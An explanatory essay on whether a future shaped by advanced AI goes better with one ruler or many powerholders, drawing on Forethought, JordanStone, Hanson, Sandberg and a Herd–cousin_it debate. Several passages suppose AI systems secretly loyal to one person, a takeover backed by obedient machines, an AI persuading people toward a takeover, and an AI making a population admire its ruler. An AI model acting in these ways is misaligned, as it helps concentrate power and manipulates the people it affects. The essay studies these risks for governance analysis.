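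The universe may contain vast numbers of agents who reason in similar ways but are too distant ever to communicate with us. An owner who spends her galaxy on a widely valued good gets evidence that many of them do the same, and she values the good wherever it exists. If she spends it on simulations of herself, she gets evidence that they simulate themselves, which is worthless to her unless those agents are her copies. Forethought measures the advantage of the widely valued good by dividing the number of correlated agents who share her wider values by the number who share her idiosyncratic ones. In an invented example, if 10 billion agents share her wider values and 1,000 of them also share her idiosyncratic ones, the advantage is a factor of 10 million. If her choice is only 1% correlated with the 10 billion but fully correlated with the 1,000, the factor is still 100,000.

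A powerholder can't hope to free-ride, because a decision to keep her galaxy would be evidence that her potential partners elsewhere will keep theirs. The number of powerholders on Earth matters much less in this case. Forethought suggests that each dollar could correspond to more than 10³⁰ dollars of shared spending elsewhere, so even a dictator would have an enormous number of partners, and eight billion more on Earth would add almost nothing. Cooperation with very different minds might also favour goods with broader appeal than happy human societies, unless civilisations capable of such cooperation all tend to value the same few things, such as survival and growth.

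All this depends on disputed claims. Under causal decision theory, people should consider only what their actions cause, and no choice made here affects a galaxy beyond our reach. Its defenders point to cases where evidence seems to be the wrong guide, such as a hypothetical gene that causes both a taste for smoking and cancer. If smoking itself were harmless, refusing a cigarette would be good news about one's genes but wouldn't prevent cancer. Supporters of evidential decision theory reply that noticing the craving already reveals the gene, so the choice adds no evidence.

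ECL also requires correlation between agents with different values. DiGiovanni (2025) argues in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* that agents may be much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. If so, the multiplier could be too small to matter. Researchers at Forethought disagree with each other about how large it is.

If ECL works, what powerholders believe about decision theory matters more than how many of them there are. Suppose a fraction c of people would act on ECL. One randomly chosen ruler would fund the shared good with probability c, and a very large number of owners would together devote about a fraction c of all resources to it. The expected amount is the same in both cases, as in the linear benchmark.

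### Who controls the institution that binds everyone?

Taxation remains the most dependable of these remedies, but someone with a galaxy's worth of machines will pay only if the tax authority can overpower her. Whoever gains control of such an authority could also use its power for other purposes.

The more people gain from coordination, the greater the risk of capture they should accept when setting up a binding authority. In the earlier example with 10 billion people, each person's satisfaction was 505 with coordination and 260 without it. If capture reduced everyone's satisfaction to zero, people should accept the authority as long as the chance of capture was below about 49%, since 505 × 0.51 is about 260. With the thousandfold gain in the galaxy example, they should accept a risk of up to 99.9%. These limits are far too high if a captor might do worse than leave people with nothing,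 and they assume that the authority, if not captured, would fund what its citizens want.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how a world authority could emerge without anyone planning one, and govern by rules written to run a research project. A project that builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most of the mental work people do, must decide whose instructions its systems will follow. The obvious choice is its own governing board, which would then control later systems too. After a large enough intelligence explosion, the project might be able to disarm every military power, stop rivals from building similar systems and claim the resources of space.

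Forethought presents this as work in progress and only one possibility. A government could take over a private project before it became too powerful. Other countries could threaten war or withhold chipmaking components until they got access to the AI systems. Such threats would be less likely to work against a coalition that already included the main military powers and chipmakers.

Forethought prefers a coalition of democracies to a single government because its members could resist if one of them became authoritarian. If five governments decide by majority and each has an independent 20% chance of turning authoritarian, the chance that at least three do is about 6%. That protection shrinks if the same pressures act on all five. It disappears if the AI systems that carry out the coalition's decisions are secretly loyal to one person, because the governments that win a vote cannot enforce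 the result.

A coalition of democracies would exclude most people, but Forethought argues that it would still keep much of the benefit of a large N, because going from one ruler to a hundred million represented citizens multiplies N by a hundred million, while going from hundreds of millions to everyone multiplies it by only about ten. Forethought also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people considered rule by a strong leader or the military a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join such a coalition. The argument about N is most persuasive if the coalition can tax. If it had to rely on voluntary contracts, the billions of people left out would matter more.

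Forethought also wants the first arrangement to expire after a fixed number of years, as the founding agreement of the satellite consortium Intelsat did, so that people can design a permanent one with the help of advanced AI. An expiry date helps only if those in charge can't ignore it. Without a share of the benefits and credible promises about their sovereignty, outsiders might steal the systems or attack the project before it was finished.

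Voting rules pose a separate problem because a country could create digital citizens very quickly. If a country with 1% of voters doubled its population every month while other countries' populations stayed constant, it would have a majority in less than seven months. Forethought therefore prefers fixed votes, weighted so that small countries don't have far more influence per person than large ones. This would prevent a country from taking over by growing its population, but the votes could eventually bear little relation to where people live.

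### Would a wide distribution last?

Even a world that started with eight billion equal owners could end up with far fewer.

Some of the reduction would be voluntary. Owners with easily satisfied preferences could sell distant galaxies to people with linear preferences, who would also be more willing to trade safe resources near Earth for distant ones that aliens might already occupy. N would stay in the billions near Earth, but if one person in ten had linear preferences, N for distant space would fall to 800 million. If bodhisattvas and rivals each made up one person in 10,000, it would fall to 1.6 million. The sellers might keep their votes, and in this last case their majority of 4,999 to 1 would let them tax the buyers' galaxies. That could preserve their say over distant space, but buyers who expected the tax would pay less or not buy.

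Differences in patience could reduce N even if nobody sold their original share. Suppose that one owner in a thousand reinvests everything and grows 10% richer each year, while the others spend half their returns and grow 5% richer. The savers would own 99% of all wealth after about 247 years. If the rates were 100% and 50%, as they might be during an intelligence explosion, they would reach 99% in about 40 years. N would fall from eight billion to about eight million, and it would fall further if some savers earned higher returns than others. A wealth tax could slow this, and so would the limited supply of galaxies, because once people have claimed everything within reach, savers can gain a larger share only if others sell.

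Countries could diverge in the same way, and much faster. In the earlier calculation, a country that started with a quarter of world output and doubled its economy every year had 99% of the total after about nine years. N would then fall to 300 million if the country had that many citizens with equal influence, or might fall to a few dozen if a small elite ran it. A treaty that fixed each country's share of space could keep N higher, but only if the other countries could still enforce it after falling behind.

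Competition could leave owners with no real choice about how to use their resources. Suppose that territory in space goes to whoever expands fastest. An owner who uses some of her resources to build flourishing societies would then lose ground to those who put everything into expansion. Since a powerholder is someone with a real say, N could fall close to zero without anyone seizing power, even if millions of owners survived. If claimed territory is easy to defend, this pressure would end once there was nothing left to claim. N would then recover to the number of surviving owners, whose values might be very different from those of the original eight billion. An agreement to limit expansion could end the race sooner, but anyone who didn't join could take territory while the members held back.

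## What harm could additional actors do?

In the auction model of bodhisattvas, rivals and easygoers, expected value never falls as the number of powerholders grows, because the worst anyone can do is outbid someone with better values. Forethought also considers a fourth type, the destroyer, and assumes that a single destroyer reduces the value of the future to zero.

Let each powerholder independently have a probability d of being a destroyer, alongside the probabilities p of being a bodhisattva and q of being a rival. The chance that N powerholders include no destroyer is (1 − d)^N. The chance that all of them are easygoers is (1 − d − p − q)^N, and in that case distant galaxies produce nothing, as before. The difference between these probabilities is the chance that somebody wants the distant galaxies and nobody destroys them. Bodhisattvas then get p/(p + q) of the galaxies on average.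 Therefore:

Expected value = p/(p + q) × [(1 − d)^N − (1 − d − p − q)^N]

When the rates are small, (1 − d)^N is close to e^(−dN). Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero then gives the number of powerholders with the highest expected value:

Best N ≈ ln(1 + (p + q)/d) / (p + q)

The table shows the results when p and q are both 1 in 10,000. (Both formulas and all the figures are calculations from the model's assumptions.)

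| Destroyer rate (d) | Best N | Expected value at the best N | Expected value with 1 million | Expected value with 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 5,500 | 19% | almost zero | almost zero |
| 1 in 100,000 | 15,200 | 41% | almost zero | almost zero |
| 1 in a million | 26,500 | 48% | 18% | almost zero |
| 1 in 10 million | 38,000 | 49.8% | 45% | almost zero |
| 1 in 100 million | 49,500 | almost 50% | 49.5% | almost zero |

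If destroyers were 10,000 times rarer, the best number of powerholders (N) would be only nine times larger. Tens of thousands of powerholders almost certainly include a bodhisattva or a rival, so adding more powerholders brings little except risk. If everyone alive held power, even a rate of 1 in 100 million would imply about 80 destroyers. For a 50% chance that eight billion people include no destroyers, the rate would have to be below about 1 in 11.5 billion.

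Forethought's "wild guess" is that d lies between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 million, with each factor of ten equally likely, and it estimates that the best number of powerholders, N, is about 10,000. If p and q are both 1 in 10,000, averaging over that range of d gives a best N of about 18,000, with an expected value of 42%. The expected value falls to 22% with a million powerholders and to about 1% with 100 million.

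All of this assumes that one person could destroy everything, which Forethought considers rather unlikely. Doubt about that assumption changes the result much more than doubt about d. If there is only a 10% chance that one person could do it, expected value peaks at about 49%, with around 30,000 powerholders, and is still 45% with eight billion. The case against a very large N therefore depends mainly on whether one actor could destroy everything.

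### Good intentions and bad judgement

People could also cause a disaster by mistake. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe a group of agents who all care only about the common good, any of whom could launch an initiative alone. If each acts on her own judgement, the initiative will go ahead more often than is best, because it takes only one agent who is too optimistic. They call this the unilateralist's curse.

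Suppose an experiment would be disastrous, and each person able to run it has an independent 1% chance of wrongly thinking it safe and running it. With a hundred such people, the chance that at least one runs it is about 63%. The calculation is the same for destroyers, but honest error may be far more common than malice.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares the unilateralist's curse to the "winner's curse" at auctions, where the winner may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less. *Unilateralist's curse* (Effective Altruism Concepts) gives examples including leaks of information about weapons, a single country deciding to engineer the climate, and the introduction of rabbits to Australia.

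Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity that would discourage people from acting alone. If a hundred people decided on the experiment by majority vote, 51 of them would have to make the same mistake before it went ahead. But the principle would also stop someone who was right when most people were wrong. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support the principle.

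That objection matters for the auction model because the model's benefits come from rare people doing unusual things. If every use of a distant galaxy needed majority approval, bodhisattvas would face the same obstacle as destroyers. Requiring consent only for acts whose effects could spread beyond the actor's own territory would restrict bodhisattvas much less.

### Could one actor destroy everything?

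Most disasters have a limited range. A pandemic or an asteroid that ended civilisation on Earth would leave settlements around other stars unharmed. JordanStone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, looks for disasters that could spread through a whole galaxy.

One possible danger is vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its most stable state, and a large enough concentration of energy might tip a small region into a more stable one. That region would then expand at the speed of light, so nobody could see it coming, and tear apart all the matter it reached. JordanStone gives a 50% chance that the laws of physics permit this, which is a separate question from whether anyone could trigger it. Another possible danger is a self-replicating machine that travels between stars and attacks any civilisation it finds. JordanStone is certain that such machines are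 possible and gives a 75% chance that they could end a galactic civilisation. These figures are one writer's guesses. A follow-up essay, *What to do in a vulnerable universe* (JordanStone, 2026), puts the chance that any danger of this sort is real at between 20% and 70%, "depending on the day".

The follow-up suggests that triggering vacuum decay would take at least the energy of a star. Dividing resources equally would not put that out of reach. If eight billion people shared 20 billion galaxies of about 100 billion stars each, everyone would own 250 billion stars.

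Risk also builds up over time. JordanStone quotes Toby Ord's point that a civilisation with 100 billion settled star systems would go through 100 billion centuries' worth of such risk every century. If each system had a one-in-a-trillion chance per century of causing a catastrophe, the combined risk would be about 10% per century, and the civilisation would have less than a 0.01% chance of lasting 10,000 years. JordanStone concludes that a catastrophe is practically certain eventually, but that follows only if the risk doesn't shrink quickly enough. If it started at 10% and halved every century, the total risk over all time would be about 19%.

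The risk depends on how many settlements can act independently, which may be very different from N. A dictator who let 100 billion settlements act independently would face the full risk. Eight billion powerholders could avoid most of it by sending the same carefully tested AI systems everywhere, although a flaw in those systems would then affect every settlement. JordanStone also notes that the danger would be much smaller if advanced civilisations tended to converge on the same values, or merely agreed not to run experiments that could destroy everyone.

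A commenter on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* argues that once a civilisation has surrounded even one star with energy collectors, almost nothing could drive it extinct unless our understanding of physics is badly wrong. The commenter thinks interstellar travel brings a small, overlooked risk of catastrophe and that the essay's title claims too much. Another commenter notes that no disaster can travel faster than light, so probes leaving in many directions at nearly that speed might put some of civilisation permanently out of reach.

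Distance would take a long time to provide that protection. Suppose a probe left Earth at 99% of the speed of light and vacuum decay began on Earth a million years later. If space weren't expanding, the bubble would catch the probe after another 99 million years, because it would close a gap of 0.99 million light years at 1% of the speed of light. The expansion of the universe would eventually carry distant settlements beyond the bubble's reach, but a catastrophe early in space settlement could still destroy nearly everything.

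Researchers disagree more broadly about whether settling space makes humanity safer. Phil Torres argues in Nautilus, drawing on evolutionary biology and international relations theory, that it could make annihilation more likely. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* replies that his picture of a war of all against all is largely flawed, and that taking it too seriously could delay or prevent a flourishing future in space.

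### Should many people have AI that can invent weapons?

Smaller-scale destruction doesn't require exotic physics. Some people conclude that only very few people should keep control of the most advanced AI. They point out that past balances of power depended on weapons that changed slowly and on rulers who needed the cooperation of those they ruled. An AI that can improve itself and invent new weapons could upset any balance within months. If millions of people had one, defenders would have to prepare for every kind of attack those systems might devise, and the first person to strike might win outright.

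Preventing such harm would mean monitoring every place where someone could build a weapon or train a stronger AI. As factories and computers shrank and spread underground, under the sea and into orbit, the surveillance would have to become more intrusive. Whoever ran it would hold most of the power that wide access was supposed to spread. On this argument, the world would either be unstable or have its power concentrated in a few hands.

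This argument is about who has dangerous capabilities, however, and a person can have a say over resources without having such capabilities. Let M be the number of actors who could destroy everything alone. The destroyer model assumes that M equals N. If eight billion people instead shared power through five governments, and only those governments had such capabilities, M would be 5. With d at 1 in 10,000, the chance of a destroyer among them would be 0.05%, and expected value would stay close to the 50% plateau. People could also own vast resources as computing power and live in virtual worlds that run on it, with no access to outside machinery. JordanStone suggests something similar as a way to avoid galactic disasters. These arrangements are only as safe as whoever controls the machinery, which brings back the danger that someone captures the institution that binds everyone else.

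Defence may also be easier than the argument assumes. JordanStone expected in 2025 that attackers would have the advantage in conflicts between star systems, but by 2026 believed that basic physics favoured defenders. A star system could surround itself with debris that would destroy anything arriving at close to the speed of light. Better defences would make d matter less for most weapons, but would not stop vacuum decay.

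Powerholders could also monitor one another. They could agree that nobody may own enough resources to cause a galactic disaster, and act together against anyone who exceeded the limit. JordanStone worries that a few of them might reject the limit and pool their resources, which becomes more likely as the number of independent civilisations grows. An enforcer with far greater resources could stop them, but might itself become corrupt or cause the disaster. JordanStone credits Jacob Watts with a less intrusive idea, which is to build a narrow oversight system into everyone's infrastructure. The system would look only for signs of a few forbidden projects, delete all other data immediately, and alert other powerholders without being able to act itself. Nobody has shown that this would work, but if it did, surveillance wouldn't have to give anyone general knowledge of people's lives.

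Forethought puts more weight on timing. It thinks a lone destroyer would most plausibly succeed by preparing in secret, far from everyone else. Other powerholders would probably anticipate this and refuse to let anyone leave the solar system without verifiable commitments. For example, someone leaving might have to use AI systems that others had inspected and that would refuse forbidden projects. Such commitments would be much easier to enforce while everyone was still within reach. JordanStone goes further and wants to ban interstellar travel until a system of government exists that can spread with the settlers, detect every route to disaster and resist any attempt to overthrow it, but admits that some of these requirements basically describe God.

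### Wasteful races for space

A race for unclaimed stars could destroy value even without weapons. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) models colonists who launch probes from star to star. He assumes that nobody can enforce property rights over unclaimed stars, because travel near the speed of light makes enforcement very hard, so whoever arrives first keeps them. He also assumes that colonists have varied goals and that colonization continues for a long time. Eventually the settlers at the frontier are those who sustain the highest average speed, because anyone slower has fallen behind.

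In Hanson's model, frontier settlers use the resources of each new star to launch more probes. Nearly all are lost on the way, and on average only one probe from each star survives to settle another, so the enormous growth at each stop produces no lasting increase in the frontier population. Forethought gives "locusts", who value fast expansion for its own sake, as an example of destroyers, but in Hanson's model competition selects for this behaviour even if no one starts with such values.

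A patient bodhisattva could reduce the damage by racing as fast as everyone else and building flourishing societies only once there was nothing left to claim. Her probes would need only a few extra instructions. If these slowed the probes by one part in a trillion, they would be a hundredth of a light year behind after travelling ten billion light years. This strategy works because the expansion of the universe limits how far anyone can travel, so the race must end. She would also have to defend what she had claimed, and her probes would have to keep her goals for billions of years.

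Sandberg (2018) calculates in *Space races* that speed need not take many resources compared with what there is to gain. One solar system would supply enough mass and energy to send thousands of tonnes of probes to each of the 10²² stars in the reachable universe at about 96% of the speed of light. If two groups race with the same technology and know each other's plans, the one with more resources wins everywhere, because it can match every probe with a faster one. The other group can only try secrecy or gamble on a few targets. A small initial advantage could therefore leave one group with everything, however many powerholders there were at the start.

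Sandberg still thinks a race could cause huge losses if the competitors don't set good ground rules before they lose contact. A competitor who fears losing a galaxy has a reason to use up its resources now. Those resources may be far more useful in the distant future, when the universe is colder and each unit of energy can support more computation. Using them early could reduce the computation they support by a factor of as much as 10³⁰.

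A single ruler would have nobody to race except aliens, and a large population under one authority could also avoid a race. Two independent powers would be enough to start one, so adding a second power may matter more than going from thousands of powers to billions. Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, argues that how our descendants behave at the frontier will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial period.

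### Threats

Sandberg assumes that owners can protect their resources by threatening to destroy them. If an invader approached, the owner could turn the matter in her territory into useless energy, so that the invader would use up more resources than it captured. Actors could also use threats to take resources from other people.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* imagines that Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice doesn't care about them at all. Alice can threaten to mistreat huge numbers of animals unless Bob gives her resources. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that carrying out the threat would use 1 unit of her resources and that Bob would give up 100 units to prevent it. She demands 50. If he gives in nine times out of ten and she carries out the threat the other time, she gains almost 45 units on average (0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 1). Unlike a partner in moral trade,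 Bob would think the world better if Alice had never existed, whether or not he gives in.

Adding powerholders creates more opportunities for threats. Ten powerholders form 45 pairs, and 10,000 form about 50 million. Most of those pairs might never threaten each other, but a wider range of values makes it easier to find something that one person hates and another can do with few resources. Forethought suggests that someone could threaten to start vacuum decay to extort concessions, even without wanting the universe to end.

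Better bargaining may make the problem worse. The unbreakable contracts that would let a bodhisattva buy distant galaxies could also let Alice bind herself to carry out a threat that she would otherwise abandon. Bob could bind himself never to give in, and if Alice knew this in time, she would have no reason to threaten him. But each would want to commit first, and if both committed without knowing what the other had done, Alice would carry out the threat.

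Threats can reduce the value of the future even if nobody carries them out. Forethought notes that people with the correct moral view may be less willing to make threats and could lose most of their resources to those who are willing. In the auction model, if bodhisattvas held half of distant space and rivals extorted two-fifths of it from them, the share of achievable value would fall from 50% to 30%.

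Executed threats could be much worse. If 1% of all resources went to carrying out threats, and each unit did 100 times as much harm as it could have done good, the total value would be slightly negative (99 − 100 = −1). The next table gives Forethought's conclusions about the chance of a mostly-great future (one that scores above 0.5) if executed threats use a small but meaningful share of resources and the parties can otherwise trade.

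| Correct moral view | Chance of a mostly-great future |
|---|---|
| Value has an upper bound, goods and bads count together, and bads don't weigh much more | Likely |
| The same, but bads weigh much more than goods | Unlikely |
| Value has an upper bound, and goods and bads count separately | Unlikely, with a total of zero at best |
| Value has no upper bound, and bads don't weigh much more | Uncertain, and unlikely unless other people's values are unusually compatible |
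| Value has no upper bound, and bads weigh much more | Unlikely |

When goods and bads count separately, the future's total value depends on the limit to bads. If that limit is at least as large as the limit to goods, the future probably reaches both, so the total is zero or less. If bads have no limit, the total is probably negative. Suffering-focused views, which give much more weight to bads, therefore lead to a bleak conclusion whether or not they set an upper bound on value.

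Forethought concludes that people should try hard to prevent value-destroying threats, even if that requires considerable sacrifice. It isn't sure that a legal system able to prevent them would be stable or acceptable to everyone, since people who expect to gain from threats would have reason to reject it. Little public research exists, partly because writing about threats might encourage them, and Forethought says it has not looked into the subject in any depth. The model includes destroyers through d, but there is no estimate of how often threats would succeed that could be used to add them in the same way. On a suffering-focused view, the danger from threats could outweigh every benefit of a large N unless the powerholders shared an authority strong enough to stop threats.

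### Unrestricted rule over a share of space

A binding division of space might prevent many of these dangers. Each powerholder would get a fixed region, and trusted machinery would stop anyone from attacking, racing into or interfering with another's territory. But it would also stop outsiders from helping the people or digital minds who lived there.

If governments divided space by population, an autocrat who ruled a sixth of humanity would receive more than three billion galaxies and could create whatever minds he liked in them. Rulers with nothing left to fear might tend to become kinder, but if he didn't, his subjects would have no remedy under a permanent treaty.

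As in the benchmark, the effect of the number of powerholders (N) depends on the moral view. If each powerholder independently has the same chance of using his share cruelly, N makes no difference on a linear view. On a view that counts bads separately from goods and sets a low limit on how much they can count, even one cruel region might reach the limit, so the near-certainty of a few such regions is much worse than a small chance of a whole universe of them.

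Other powerholders could engage in moral trade by paying a cruel ruler to stop. But if they were known to pay, someone with no interest in cruelty could threaten it to extort money from them. A treaty could instead set minimum standards from the start, such as a ban on torture and a right to leave, and use the monitoring for weapons to find victims too. JordanStone lists preventing astronomical suffering as a requirement for any government of the galaxy, partly for everyone else's safety. JordanStone thinks the wish to end such suffering is the most likely motive for deliberately setting off a galactic catastrophe, so cruelty in one region could endanger all the others.

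Powerholders would need to agree on such standards before they divided space. A ruler strong enough to demand a large share might also be strong enough to refuse the standards. The others would then have to choose between fighting him and abandoning anyone who later lived under his rule.

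## Would one ruler have worse values than many powerholders?

The models so far draw powerholders at random from humanity. Real powerholders would gain their positions through elections, business, inheritance or force, and holding power might then change them. If the way rulers gain power or the experience of holding it gives them worse values than ordinary people, a single ruler could do worse than the models predict, even in the linear benchmark, where the number of powerholders alone makes no difference.

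In that benchmark, expected value equals p, the chance that a powerholder has the right values, so the comparison depends on which kinds of people are more likely to win a struggle for sole power, and by how much. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a tenth of humanity has the right values, but each of these people is only a fifth as likely as anyone else to win. The winner then has the right values with a probability of 0.1 × 0.2 / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9), or about 2%. If everyone held an equal share of power, there would be no selection and expected value would be 10%. But if people with the right values were five times as likely to win, a single ruler would be the better choice, with an expected value of about 36%.

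### Who wins a struggle for power?

*Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) argues that malevolent people may be more common among political, military and business leaders than in the general population, partly because they crave power more and partly because their traits may help them get it. Althaus and Baumann call people malevolent if they have very high levels of at least some of four overlapping traits, which psychologists call the dark tetrad: Machiavellianism (manipulating others for one's own ends), narcissism, psychopathy (callousness and a lack of guilt) and sadism.

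This selection is probably strongest where people win power by force. Without the rule of law, anyone who hesitates to murder a rival or betray a friend is at a serious disadvantage. A one-person coup is such a contest, whereas voters and small shareholders have influence without having to defeat anyone. Selection for malevolence should therefore weaken as the number of powerholders (N) grows.

Other pressures work in the opposite direction. In *How risky would it be if powerful AI obeyed one or a few people?* (2026), a debate on the forum LessWrong between Seth Herd and a user called cousin_it, Herd points out that power often goes to people who seem trustworthy and cooperative, because they need broad support. But someone who seizes power with an army of loyal machines needs very few supporters, so this check would be weakest when one person could take everything. A commenter adds that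 good people might refuse to carry out even a bloodless takeover. Herd expects their AI systems to persuade them by warning that someone worse would win otherwise, though people with fewer scruples wouldn't need persuading.

Herd guesses that less than 1% of humanity is sadistic towards most other beings. For the people most likely to gain control of advanced AI, he puts the risk of a truly horrible outcome at 1–10%. If the true figures were 1% and 10%, and sadists were the only source of the risk, a sadist would be 11 times as likely as a non-sadist to end up in control, because the odds of being a sadist would rise from 1:99 across humanity to 1:9 for whoever took control. Equal shares would put 1% of resources in sadists' hands, while a single ruler would bring a 10% chance that a sadist held all of them.

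None of these rates comes from measurement, and malevolence is hard to measure. Althaus and Baumann note that most studies of psychopaths examine prisoners, so they miss people who were never caught. Clever, self-controlled malevolent people can lie on questionnaires and may never see a therapist or a judge. Even experienced politicians misjudge them. Churchill said that Chamberlain had been wrong to trust Hitler, but thought he himself was right to trust Stalin. *What is malevolence*, a later essay, adds that people with these traits may also have moral convictions, which makes them harder to recognise.

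The historical evidence may also be biased. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that historians may look for cruelty in leaders who caused disasters and overlook it in those who did good. They list several people who rose to power in fairly autocratic systems and used it comparatively well, including Mikhail Gorbachev and Lee Kuan Yew. They also cite Gallagher and Allen (2014), who found that American presidents with higher scores for altruism were less likely to use military force. This finding supports the view that a leader's personality matters, but it provides little evidence about how often struggles for power favour malevolent people.

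A ruler who isn't malevolent can still be dangerous if they are a fanatic. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* examines people who combine absolute certainty, hatred of outsiders and a willingness to use any amount of violence. It counts 116 episodes of mass violence since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people and together killed 266 million. The ten worst killed 181 million, and the essay identifies fanaticism as a major driver of eight of them. The exceptions are Leopold II's rule in the Congo, which it attributes mainly to greed, and the First World War. The ranking involves debatable choices, such as splitting the Second World War into three entries, and every case had several causes.

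Fanatics would be willing to use extreme measures in a struggle for power, and they attract devoted followers. But *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* also lists handicaps, including poor judgement about facts and difficulty building broad coalitions. Spreading power among many people wouldn't exclude fanatics, because at least hundreds of millions of people hold fanatical views. If 400 million of the world's eight billion people did, dividing all resources equally among everyone would give fanatics 5%, perhaps permanently.

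### Does power corrupt people or improve them?

Holding power might make a decent person worse. Althaus and Baumann accept that power tends to corrupt, citing Bendahan and colleagues' *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015) and Cislak and colleagues' *Power corrupts, but control does not* (2018). But no experiment can reproduce the position of someone who rules the world with superintelligent help and fears nobody, and no historical ruler has held it. Herd and cousin_it disagree mainly about whether evidence from lesser kinds of power applies to such a ruler. They still disagreed after exchanging and revising drafts for about ten rounds over a month.

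Herd thinks secure power "probably purifies". He agrees that power has gone together with corruption throughout history, but he blames the competition and insecurity that came with it. A king who lost his throne might die under torture along with his family, so he had good reason to treat people as threats. His advisers had good reason to flatter him. A ruler with an obedient superintelligent AI and no rivals would have neither problem. Herd thinks circumstances shape how most people behave and, over time, their character, and that people change much more than we usually assume. If so, a ruler who is safe and well informed for centuries should become kinder.

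His longer essay, *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), puts the chance of good or very good outcomes under a single ruler at 90–99% and the chance of very bad outcomes at 1–10%, which leaves almost no probability for a permanently mediocre future. He argues that most historical cruelty had practical motives. Leopold wanted the Congo's rubber, and Russian nobles would have impoverished themselves by freeing their serfs. He attributes much of the remaining suffering to ignorance. For example, a regional party chief promised Khrushchev he would triple meat production, and met his target by slaughtering so many animals that he crippled production for years. Herd thinks a ruler with superintelligent machines would not need to exploit anyone and could make all his subjects richer than kings while giving up almost nothing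 himself. The historical research behind this is thin, and Herd admits that he learned everything he knows about late Russian serfdom from AI models.

cousin_it draws the opposite lesson from Leopold, who was good to Belgians and horrible to the Congolese at the same time. Since the ruler was the same man, cousin_it concludes that the difference in power explains the abuse. The comparison is neat, but it can't settle the matter, because the Congolese were also the ones with the rubber. His other example is the early United States, which didn't need Native Americans' labour and treated them terribly anyway. Herd replies that it wanted their land. That answer should worry anyone whose ruler has linear preferences. An easygoer with a galaxy to spare has no reason to take his subjects' land, but someone who wants as many copies of himself as possible can always use more matter.

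cousin_it also doubts that great wealth would make a ruler generous to the people who happen to be alive. He could create new creatures that he liked better, or keep his favourite humans and discard the rest. A ruler who sincerely wanted to help everyone might still impose his religion or ideology on them, for example through conversion therapy for gay people. His moral views might also drift towards self-aggrandisement if his AI always agreed with him. If several rulers competed, those who spent least on ordinary people would have an advantage and would probably win. Herd thinks that even 1% of a rapidly growing economy would give people more than they have ever had, and that intense competition would be brief. cousin_it answers that competition can consume any amount of resources. He points to easily preventable homelessness in rich countries as evidence that people aren't naturally very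 generous.

cousin_it thinks history supports sharing power with the people it affects. He says that famines in India killed many millions under British rule and stopped at independence. Herd thinks wide access to AI that can invent weapons would be more dangerous than a single ruler, while cousin_it expects defences to keep up. Both would prefer either no superintelligent AI or one that acts on good values instead of obeying particular people.

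Comfort might also prevent the growth that Herd expects. One commenter on the debate argues that people usually improve morally because of hardship and discontent, and compares the ruler to a three-year-old who gets whatever he asks for and never has to grow up. A ruler could ask his AI to help him become a better person, but he might first make a request that permanently removed his wish to improve. If the daily chance were one in a million for the request to improve and three in a million for the harmful one, he would almost certainly make one of them eventually. But the chance that he asked to improve first would never exceed one in four, however long he lived.

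Herd answers that his case doesn't require anyone to change. A person who cares even slightly more about others' wellbeing than about their suffering could tell the AI to make life better for people, and it would. This claim is weaker and more plausible than the claim that power makes people better. One critic of Herd's longer essay isn't reassured, because the critic thinks ordinary evil consists of hurting people for a small gain in profit or pleasure, and a ruler with no need for profit could still hurt people for pleasure. Another commenter suggests that a perfectly safe ruler would still care about his reputation and might control people's culture to protect it. Herd thinks the easiest way for a ruler to win people's approval would be to give them good lives. He concedes that a ruler could instead have his AI make everyone admire him, but says this needn't be very harmful in itself,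 which many people would dispute.

The prediction that people improve is weakest for the rulers who would do the most harm. In *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, Althaus argues that sadists who approve of their own sadism would resist any process that might change it, and that fanatical ideologies treat doubt as evil. He quotes Holden Karnofsky, who has written about AI risk, as seeing no reason to assume that a head of state with really bad values would become nice after gaining power. In *David Althaus's Shortform*, Althaus suggests that some fanatics would rather use AI to make reality fit their beliefs than give up those beliefs. Herd largely accepts this. By "purify" he means that a person's values become more coherent, which is very good if they are good overall and very bad if they aren't. His account therefore implies that secure power makes the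 choice of ruler matter even more.

Good values can also change later. In the comments on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a coauthor argues that the values of whoever holds power matter more than the balance of power, noting that wars between states were unusually rare while the United States dominated the world from about 1990 to 2015. A reader responds that nobody can guarantee that a powerful agent will stay benevolent, so the only protection is for others to have enough power to restrain it. *All Watched Over* (2026) credits American success to checks and balances rather than saintly presidents. Having many powerholders doesn't automatically provide such checks. If a good ruler had a 1% chance per century of permanently turning bad, he would have a 37% chance of still being good after 10,000 years. If a million independent owners each faced the same risk, those who were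 still good would hold 37% of the resources on average. If value is linear in resources, the two cases have the same expected value, unless the owners can correct or restrain each other.

### Good by which standard?

The dispute is partly about what counts as a good future. Herd calls a future good if both the people living in it and thoughtful people today would approve of it. cousin_it is mainly concerned with how a ruler would treat ordinary people. The models in this literature measure how much of the achievable value a future would realise, a standard that can give very different answers.

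If a ruler made everyone on Earth rich, free and happy but left the rest of the universe empty, the future would be good by Herd's standard, but on a linear view it would be worth less than a twenty-billionth of what was possible. The two standards can also disagree in the other direction. If a ruler replaced humanity with creatures he preferred, as cousin_it fears, people alive today would consider it a catastrophe. But if those creatures flourished throughout the reachable universe, the result might be near-best on a linear view in which it doesn't matter who exists.

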